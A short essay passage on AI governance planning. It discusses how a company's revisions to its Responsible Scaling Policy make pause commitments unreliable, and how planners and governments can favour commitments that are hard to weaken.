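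*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from within Anthropic, points out that the company had always kept the right to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It also concedes that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself. Anthropic then revised the policy more often, issuing five versions between February and July 2026, compared with four in the previous 29 months.

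Adaptive planning includes revision, and a company should change a threshold that turns out to measure the wrong thing. Dropping a promised action because keeping the promise would now hurt the company is different. A pause hurts a company most when competitors are close behind, which is also when a planner would most want to rely on it. In Dewar's terms, a plan that counted on Anthropic to pause rested on an assumption that was both load-bearing and vulnerable.

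Planners can hedge by checking how each commitment could be changed and giving more weight to those that can't be weakened without notice or outside approval. A law is usually harder to change than a company policy, though legislators can repeal it. Governments may also be tempted to back out of their own triggers, since the next stage of a detection programme may be due in a year of budget cuts. They can make this harder by setting the money aside in advance and having the next stage begin automatically when the trigger is met, unless the legislature votes to stop it.
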